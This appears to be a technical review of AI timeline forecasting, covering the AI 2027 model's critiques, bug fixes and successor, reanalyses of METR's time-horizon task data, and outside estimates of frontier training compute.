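| The model's own superexponential curve, with AI assistance | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant, at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant, at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of the six. Mid-2026 has since passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the first two rows. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and agreed that past data could not settle the shape of the curve.

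The forecasters rely instead on two arguments that time horizons will grow superexponentially, meaning faster than exponentially. The first is that METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, so an AI that beats humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI arrives, growth must have been superexponential at some point. METR's researchers had written the same. The second argument is that very long tasks draw on a small set of shared skills, such as planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. Improving those skills helps with all long tasks, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. On reflection, the forecasters thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

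The first argument is sound, but it shows only that the curve bends upwards somewhere. The dates in the April model depend on the bend having already started, at 15-minute tasks. If doublings stay at 4.5 months until AI can do month-long tasks, and each one after that is 10% shorter than the last, reaching Lifland's threshold takes about 65 months. That is much closer to the 73 months it takes with constant doublings than to the 37 months on the original curve. Even if each doubling after month-long tasks is 30% shorter, it takes about 56 months.

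Lifland's intuitions fit a late bend better. He estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His answers worked out to each doubling shrinking by about 7% between hours and weeks, and by about 30% between weeks and years. He expected the effect to become substantial between weeks and months.

His May 2025 update moved in this direction. It gave a 25% chance that the curve bends from the start, with the total chance of a bend rising to about 90% as horizons grow. titotal objected that if the bend comes later, the recent speed-up in METR's data can't be evidence for it, and that speed-up was its only empirical support. This seems right, and it leaves only the two conceptual arguments for the curve.

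### A missing subtraction

titotal's critique exposed an error in the formula for how much AI speeds up AI research. The model starts with AI making algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. In Lifland's version, this rises to 8.5 times when a superhuman coder arrives. The code had to calculate the speedups in between.

The model raised the speed from 1.1 to 8.5 times normal at a constant percentage rate, which gives 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^½, or 3.06, at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to apply the constant rate only to the extra speed, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add the 1 back, which gives 1.87. The model then averaged the result with 1, because half of AI progress came from computation, which AI assistance did not speed up. Overall progress at the halfway point therefore ran at twice the normal speed instead of the intended 1.4 times.

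titotal found the problem by running the model backwards. In 2022, according to the published formula, AI research moved at about 0.6 of its normal speed, as if AI tools had been getting in researchers' way. Jurkovic's own estimate in the write-up was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. titotal concluded that the equation had no justification. The forecasters recognised it as a bug, because it did not match what they had intended.

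Readers can check the size of the effect by hand. With Lifland's central values, doublings of constant length take 73 months, and making the system fast and cheap adds 4. AI assistance cuts these 77 months to about 40 under the published formula and to about 50 under the intended one. On the superexponential curve, the figures are 21 and 27 months. These calculations ignore a slowdown that the code applies from 2029. In the full simulation, the forecasters found that fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months.

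The fix also made the superexponential runs fit METR's older data much better and the exponential runs fit the earliest points worse. The forecasters say that the good fit owed a lot to luck, since nobody had run the model backwards before publication. They add that they would have caught the bug if they had done so.

### Calculations that never reached the forecast

At least one mismatch was not a bug. For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and projected that AI would match the best humans in 2026. titotal could not find this calculation in the simulation, which instead took the date directly from each forecaster. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

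titotal at first accused the write-up of leaving these ranges out, then found them in a table and apologised. The forecasters maintain that anyone could see they had adjusted the fitted curve by judgement, since two people could not otherwise have got different dates from it. But they agreed that the text had been unclear and added a sentence. They also conceded that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and dropped it from the next model.

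In AI 2027's sensitivity analysis, changing the test's assumed maximum score hardly moved the forecast date, but the maximums tried were all around 2.0, above the 1.5 that counted as matching the best humans. titotal also pointed out that with a maximum of 1.4, AI never reaches 1.5. The write-up now limits the claim to the range tested.

A widely shared graph had a similar problem. Its dotted curve showed time horizons rising towards the scenario's 2027. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. titotal found nothing in the public code that drew the curve. Lifland confirmed that it was only a rough illustration and generated real simulation runs for comparison. The published curve lay at the edge of those runs. The forecasters later found that the curve did not match its caption either, because the code behind it had applied the 15% to the wrong quantity.

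Two of them had used this graph to present new test results as weak support for the forecast. In their reply they apologise but note that the model's central run had lower horizons for 2025, so a correct graph would have made the same results look more favourable to them. An outsider could not have worked this out from the published materials, which did not include the graph's code.

### How far the corrections moved the date

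With Lifland's inputs, the first method originally gave a median date of August 2027 for a superhuman coder. His May 2025 update moved it 18 months later, to February 2029, and he credits Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. Fixing the bug exposed by titotal's better-known critique added another 9 months, moving the median to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500.

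Johnson's largest change, which shifted the forecast by about 13 months, was to add diminishing returns to software research. In the April version, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software kept improving twice as fast indefinitely. The new version assumed that each further gain takes more research than the last, as Davidson's model does. This changed the model's structure, but it was also close to correcting an error, because the forecasters later said they hadn't realised that the old version assumed no diminishing returns. Delaying the superexponential bend added about 5 months, and each of the remaining changes made a difference of 3 months or less.

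The *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* treats revisions of this size as normal in a young field. titotal objected more fundamentally to publishing such a model at all, or at least to presenting it as rigorous research that people might base life decisions on. titotal offered no alternative forecast, arguing that it would be just as shaky.

The forecasters answer that people can't avoid betting on AI timelines. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is making such a bet even if they refuse to give a number. The forecasters argue that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and that publishing the model lets others find its flaws.

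The record supports the forecasters on that last point. The bug came to light within about three months because the code was public. On presentation, titotal has the better case. By the group's own count, which titotal quotes, almost a million people visited the site within weeks. The forecasters reply that the scenario went viral and the timelines model did not. But they did not add a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement until December 2025, eight months after release. A month earlier, they had noted in the scenario that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later.

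### The successor

On 31 December 2025 the forecasters' group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the model with the AI Futures Model. The new model still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but it represents the parts of AI research separately, including coding, choosing experiments and the computing power to run them. The simulation starts in 2012 so that anyone can compare its results with what happened, and a website lets visitors change the inputs.

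The forecasters measured the effect of the new design by running both models with median inputs. On its superexponential curve the old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one gave December 2031. They traced the five years roughly as follows:

- About two years came from AI giving less help before it can code unaided. This includes diminishing returns and the correction of the interpolation bug.
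- About one year came from counting the computation that experiments need.
- About one year came from slower expected growth in computation and research staff.
- About one year came from revised input values. Some seven months of this reflected 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted.

New measurements therefore explain much less of the change than new structure does.

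Comparing the two models' headline dates can mislead because they are for different milestones. The new model's milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. It doesn't have to meet the superhuman coder's requirements for speed and number of copies, so it should arrive earlier.

The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the growth curve. When Kokotajlo switched his version of the model from superexponential to exponential growth, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With a doubling time of about 4 months, however, the exponential version gave 2030.

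Outside checks of the successor have been smaller than titotal's. One reader used the website to vary how quickly doublings get easier, and noticed that the time from automated coding to superintelligence also changed, from 2.7 years to more than 4. That looked like an error, since the setting was supposed to affect only the first stage, before coding is automated. A developer used a different setting to delay the end of the first stage by the same amount and got nearly the same result. The likely explanation was that the second stage then started later, when computation grows more slowly. The same reader had trouble finding all the equations in one place and asked a language model to compile them, but it only partly succeeded.

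### The 2026 revisions

The first revision came mostly from new evidence. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), newer AI systems had stayed on the faster trend in METR's data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. This was a judgement prompted by evidence, and its effect is easy to bound because a factor of three is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, out of a total revision of about a year and a half.

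In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways of forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts became slightly earlier. AI Futures Project found the agreement somewhat encouraging, but acknowledged in a footnote that the forecasters may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen results from a simplified version before setting some of his inputs.

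The same update corrected an approximation in the code that had begun to make the forecast dates too early. It also specified that, from then on, the forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, although the documentation implied the opposite, so part of any difference between earlier and later medians could come from the change of definition.

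The group has also compared actual events with the original scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This check doesn't use the model's equations, but it assumes the scenario got the order of events roughly right.

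The latest revision, on 10 November 2026, was the most abrupt. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on that measure. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. At this milestone, which is more advanced than the Automated Coder, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

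| Revision | Forecast | Before | After | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder, Lifland's inputs | August 2027 | February 2029 | New structure |
| Late 2025 | The same | February 2029 | November 2029 | Corrected error |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder, old model against new | January 2027 | December 2031 | Mostly new structure |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | New evidence |
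| April 2026 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | New evidence and one changed judgement |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo | even odds before 2029 | likely in 2027 | New evidence |

The November forecast depends heavily on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, a share that reproduces the forecasters' figure of 1.7, the part due to AI could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 times. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors, which they thought very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion, and asked readers for corrections.

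The forecast's return to 2027 doesn't mean the April 2025 equations were right. The old model's early dates came partly from a formula that overstated how much AI would help with research in the years before a superhuman coder, and the model would have given the same dates whatever METR found in 2026.

### How the two models answer the five questions

Both models list their inputs well. The April 2025 table gives a value and some reasoning for nearly every input, and the main exception is the unexplained 10%.

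Both models also have public formulas, but these can be of little use on their own. The first model's code was available and its write-up was long, yet the two treated AI assistance differently, and the write-up described an important curve only in a sentence. The successor's website explains its equations, but at least one expert reader found them hard to piece together.

The trend is towards less access to raw data. METR publishes the time horizons that both models use, but the 2026 revisions increasingly depend on how much AI is speeding up work inside companies, which outsiders cannot measure.

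The forecasters have become much better at recording their judgements. In April 2025 they stated no method for their final adjustments. By August 2026, Brendan Halstead was explaining that he had cut his model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because 70% felt too confident. A reader who disagrees can put the 70% back.

They also keep a good record of versions, with dated notes in the old write-up and estimates of how far each change in the May update moved the median. But as far as titotal could tell, the original code started the simulation from the date on the user's computer, so two people who ran identical code on different days could get different forecasts.

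## Reanalysing the task data behind time-horizon forecasts

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* and its successor start from METR's time horizons, so errors in those measurements also affect the forecast dates. METR publishes enough of its results for outsiders to refit the horizons. Several people have done so, and found similar growth rates but substantially different horizons for individual models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in early 2026, reasonable changes to the analysis reduce the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 7 or 8.

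### From test runs to a doubling time

METR gives AI agents a set of software tasks and records how long skilled humans take to do the same work. Since early 2026 the set has had 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, ranging from one second to just under 30 hours. Each AI usually attempts each task eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to each AI's results:

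p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes humans a time t. The curve has two adjustable values. One is h, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, which is its 50% time horizon. The other is the slope b, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 makes (t/h)^b equal to 1/4, so

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/b)

Two AIs with the same 50% horizon can therefore have very different 80% horizons. If h is 120 minutes, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, and a slope of 0.9 gives about 26 minutes.

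| Task length | Success with b = 0.6 | Success with b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 95% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 87% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 22% |

Tasks in the same family resemble each other, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR gets a confidence interval by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws families, tasks and attempts at random from the real results and refits the curve to see how much the horizon varies.

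The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. The slope of that line gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so its method does not build in the exponential pattern.

### What outsiders can download

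METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries the time-horizon chart and links to the analysis code and raw data. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counted 41,629 runs in the first public release and 24,008 in the second. Each record includes the task's length and whether that length was measured by timing humans or estimated. The lengths are estimates for 29% of the tasks, and for most of the longest ones.

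Outsiders cannot see most of the tasks, because METR has published the instructions and solutions for only 34 of the 228. The data also include only the geometric mean time of the successful human attempts at each task, not the individual times.

In December 2025 the LessWrong user shash42 used these records to show, in *How to game the METR plot*, that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long. The leading models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025, so these few tasks largely determined how the year's progress looked.

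When METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. This modest 18% drop in doubling time has a larger effect on longer forecasts. Going from 12 hours to the 250 hours that Jurkovic required for a superhuman coder takes 4.4 doublings, so the shorter doubling time makes that date about three months earlier. Lifland required 20,000 hours, which makes the date seven months earlier.

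### Four curves through the same results

Jonas Moss posted a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data on LessWrong in February 2026. METR's curve predicts success from a task's length alone. Moss instead used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, treating the AIs as students and the tasks as questions. In this model, a task's difficulty depends on its length plus a random amount specific to that task.

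The random part of task difficulty, which task length doesn't explain, was large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for an AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, two curves that accelerated, and one that levelled off. The straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon, gave a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's figure. All four fitted the data almost equally well, with the same average squared error of 0.067, but their forecasts diverged widely after the last data point. The levelling curve almost never reached month-long tasks.

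Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably rule out some of the shapes. Moss refitted all four with the older results, and their scores for predictive accuracy moved slightly closer together. All four fitted poorly around a bend in the trend near the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even with more data and better statistics, past results did not show which shape future growth would take. titotal had reached the same conclusion about the *AI 2027* model using 11 data points and much simpler curves.

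### The disputed 80% horizon

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on what "80% success" means. It could mean an 80% success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length, or a success rate that averages 80% over all tasks of that length. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of completing an average one-hour task, 97% for an easier one and 35% for a harder one. Its average over the three is 71%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy task raises it. Tasks must be shorter for the average to reach 80%, so the second meaning gives a shorter horizon.

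For the newest model in the first version of Moss's analysis, METR reported an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. Moss got about 110 minutes when defining the horizon for tasks of average difficulty, and about 5 minutes when defining it for the average over all tasks. The second definition is more useful to someone about to give an AI a task, since they won't know in advance whether it is unusually hard.

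Moss had assumed that METR was using something like the first definition. Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that its method is closer to the second. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so failures on unusually hard tasks already flatten the slope. Moss conceded that the original description was wrong but still doubted that METR's figure matched either definition.

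Barry also built a Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected much of the disagreement came from tasks with estimated lengths. If someone estimates that a five-hour task takes one hour, the task looks unusually hard for its length. Moss's model counts that error as variation in difficulty, which lowers the average.

A later calculation of Barry's offers a fairly direct test. One of the curves he fitted to Opus 4.6 assumes no particular shape and smooths the success rates of tasks of similar length, so it averages over easy and hard tasks, as the second definition requires. His published figures imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes from that curve and about 70 from METR's, so the tenfold reduction doesn't appear, at least for this model.

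### Why Opus 4.6 could have 12 hours or 7

Barry made that calculation in March 2026, as part of a check of METR's modelling choices. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting routine, which included regularisation, a penalty that grows with the square of the slope. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, and for the strongest models, a shallower curve gives a longer 50% horizon. Removing the penalty's effect lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

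Slopes matter so much for these models because the task set has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve. When Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed data showed better performance. The logistic model gives failures on very short tasks a very low probability, so a few real failures had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the slope rises from about 0.6 to more than 0.9, and the 80% horizon almost doubles.

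He then tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. Their estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% time horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon, and most lowered the 50% figure. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI, one of the simplest options, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. It puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, calculated by hand from Barry's figures. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on METR's public data and also found that the shared slope predicted better on nearly every measure. These results make a good case for preferring the 8-hour estimate to the 12-hour one.

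Leaving out the public tasks produced the largest single drop. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Training on the public tasks could have produced this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

Barry traced almost all of the drop to RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that the previous version had always failed. Opus 4.6 is also good at other optimisation tasks, so Barry thinks its RE-Bench results are genuine and the drop shows how much a few long tasks can matter. If he is right, the 12-hour figure reflects a lucky match between one model's strengths and METR's choice of long tasks, rather than cheating.

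All of these figures fall within METR's published interval for the model, which is 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Barry concludes that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. His results also suggest against treating the middle of the interval as the best guess, since most of the alternatives he tried gave lower figures.

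### Errors in the human times

METR's interval does not account for errors in the task lengths. Using tasks with several timings, or with both a timing and an earlier estimate, Barry found that 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of about four. By the same method, the average of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6, making it much more accurate than an estimate.

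Random errors in recorded task times can inflate time horizons rather than cancel out. The longest recorded times are probably long partly because they are overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models that can solve those tasks. To estimate the effect, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. He had little confidence in the exact figure and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

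In November 2026 the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the same problem from outside METR in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and published the code. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR averages only the times of successful attempts. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of those who finish a task understate its difficulty when many people fail it. If all the times were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

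The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because if all human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon changes by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler identified one possible error of this kind and asked METR for the data to test it. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.5 doublings. If the longest tasks take ordinary engineers twice as long as recorded, there were 8.5 doublings over the same period, and the doubling time is about 12% shorter. Barry's noise correction, applied to Opus 4.6 alone, lengthens the doubling time by about 9%. The two errors could partly cancel,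 but nobody outside METR can tell without the individual times.

### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, questioned the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AIs in the data. They found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose almost steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

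Their estimates predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the three methods gave nearly the same curves, so a forecast that starts from the latest horizon changes little. A forecast based on the shape of the whole trend is affected more, because a small gain in ability greatly lengthens a model's horizon when it crosses the flat stretch. Some of the apparent acceleration or slowing in the older points could come from this effect.

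The reanalysis also calculated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart seems to track ability very well, even where its units of human time are misleading. The reanalysis did not challenge the exponential growth.

### What the curve cannot reveal about long tasks

Some researchers have used METR's curve to study how AI agents fail during a task. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, which would give it a half-life. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, this implies an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, but the fitted curve gives only about 70 minutes. Ord later concluded that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on.

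Forecasts depend on whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, halving the rate doubles the horizon. If the rate instead falls as steeply as in some fits to METR's data, halving it throughout the task more than triples the horizon, so the same steady improvement would make the horizon grow much faster.

Zhao proved that the curve is not enough to tell whether agents become less likely to fail as they work longer on a task. If each task has a constant failure rate but some tasks have higher rates than others, failure still appears to become less likely over time in the pooled results, because the tasks on which agents go longest without failing are mostly the easy ones.

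Repeated runs contain some of the missing information. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of runs by one AI on one task were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if each run were an independent draw from METR's curve. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore mostly means that the AI can reliably do about half of all two-hour tasks. Zhao used this consistency to look for a falling failure rate and found no clear evidence of one in more than 600 combinations of AI and method. Zhao doesn't treat this result as evidence against a falling rate, and the test relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

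One of those assumptions is that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested it on chains of simple arithmetic with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. Three more experiments, including one with a different model, gave the same result. Arithmetic chains differ from software projects, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from METR's existing tasks to ones that take months.

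### The November 2026 measurements

By late 2026 the old tasks had become too easy for the leading models. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

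Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement, so a single time horizon cannot represent their performance on both these tasks and verifiable ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

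Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks, and appendices on how METR estimated difficulty and timed humans. The reanalyses by Zhao and by Nguyen and Fithian used the two earlier sets of tasks, so they can't confirm the 27-hour figure. The problems they and Barry found are likely to matter more on the new tasks. Very long tasks are expensive to time, which makes METR rely more on estimates, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond the range already tested.

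Reanalysing METR's task data cannot settle how well the tasks represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with OpenAI's figures for tasks its own researchers had given to AI, and found the METR-style horizons 33 times longer. But Naam inferred those horizons from the models' scores on a different index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's side of the comparison because the tasks are internal.

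### How far each change moves a forecast

Because horizons grow exponentially, even a large change in today's horizon moves a forecast date relatively little. The table converts the main findings into months, assuming that horizons double every four months and that the forecaster keeps the same threshold.

| Change | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's regularisation fix, recent models | up to 20% lower | about 1 month later |
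| One slope for all AIs, Opus 4.6 | 30% lower | 2 months later |
| Private tasks only, Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | 3 months later |
| Barry's noise correction, Opus 4.6 | 36% lower | 2 to 3 months later |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher | 1 to 2 months earlier |
| All human times wrong by the spread between people | 2.3 times higher or lower | 5 months either way |
| Moss's 80% horizon | about 10 times lower | 13 months later |

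The shape of future growth has a much larger effect. In the *AI 2027* hand calculation, it made a difference of three years for Lifland's threshold. METR's data support rapid exponential growth up to now, with a doubling time that changes little across methods of analysis. The data are not enough to give precise horizons for the best models or to show whether growth will speed up or slow down.

### How the time-horizon data answer the five questions

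METR lists every task's length and marks which lengths are estimates, so each input has a value and a source. The individual times are missing, which matters because they may contain the one error that could seriously bias the growth rate.

The formula and code are public and simple enough to check by hand, yet METR corrected the regularisation mistake only in March 2026.

METR shares more of its raw data than most forecasters do. Anyone can refit its model to tens of thousands of runs, but outsiders can repeat the tests on only about 15% of the tasks. METR has a good reason to keep the rest private, because companies could train their models on published tasks. But this means outsiders can't judge whether a private task that seems unusually hard is really hard or just badly specified.

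The main judgements in the data are the choice of tasks and the estimated task lengths. METR labels the estimates, so a critic can drop them and refit the curve. A critic can't correct the choice of tasks in the same way, because the data don't include results for tasks that METR left out.

METR numbers its data releases and dates its corrections. The first two releases share 155 tasks, so outsiders can separate the effect of new tasks from that of new models.

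## Inputs that only the laboratories hold

Anyone can download METR's test results and refit them. Forecasts also need figures from inside AI companies, such as how much computation a training run took, how good the unreleased models are, and how much AI speeds up their researchers. Outsiders have to estimate these figures or take the companies' word for them. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of them, and Anthropic's figures suggest that outsiders had attributed too much of its progress to computation and too little to better algorithms.

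### Estimating a training run from outside

An outsider who knows something about the hardware can multiply four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. If a company runs 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the run takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

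The errors also multiply. If the number of chips and the length of the run are both off by a factor of two in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of four, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶. Independent errors sometimes cancel, so the typical combined error is smaller, a factor of about 2.7. That still gives a range from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁶, so the outsider can't tell whether the run passed 10²⁶, the threshold in California's AI law, SB 53.

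Epoch AI also uses a method that needs no hardware details, counting about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 300 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But companies rarely publish either number for their best models, so outsiders work backwards from prices, as Crox did, or from spending.

Outsiders can infer little about any single run from a laboratory's total spending on computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. On the chips in the example, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $140 million, less than 2% of the quarter's spending, so a run ten times larger would also fit within the total.

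### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave outsiders a figure to compare with their estimates of training compute. Kaplan (2026) reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10²⁶ limit includes the later stages of training.

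Companies usually keep their training compute figures from competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that publishing them had a drawback but thought the issue mattered more, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June.

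Anthropic did not say which models fall under the limit. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that "most" is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models exceeding it. So someone who estimated 2 × 10²⁶ for a particular Claude model knows that such estimates tend to be too high, but can't tell whether their own is.

### Less computation means better algorithms

A forecaster who infers effective compute from a model's abilities can find the efficiency of its algorithms by division:

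algorithmic efficiency = effective compute / training compute

If outsiders overestimate training compute, they underestimate algorithmic efficiency by the same factor. Suppose effective compute has grown 12x a year for two years, or 144-fold. Outsiders estimate that training compute grew 16-fold, which leaves a ninefold gain from algorithms, or 3x a year. If the newer model used only a quarter of the compute they estimated, training compute grew fourfold and algorithms improved 36-fold, or 6x a year.

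If outsiders had overestimated the older model by the same factor, the growth rates would not change. Anthropic's limit covers only models released in 2026, so it can't show whether the overestimate has grown. But Kaplan says algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities, which fits the higher rate.

The forecast date may not move. Total growth is 12x a year under either split between computation and algorithms, so the 200,000-fold distance in Crox's update of Davidson's model still takes 4.9 years to cover. The split matters if training runs stop growing, because algorithms alone would then cover the distance in 11 years at 3x a year, but in under 7 years at 6x. The faster rate would make limits on computation less effective at slowing AI, as backslashN observed.

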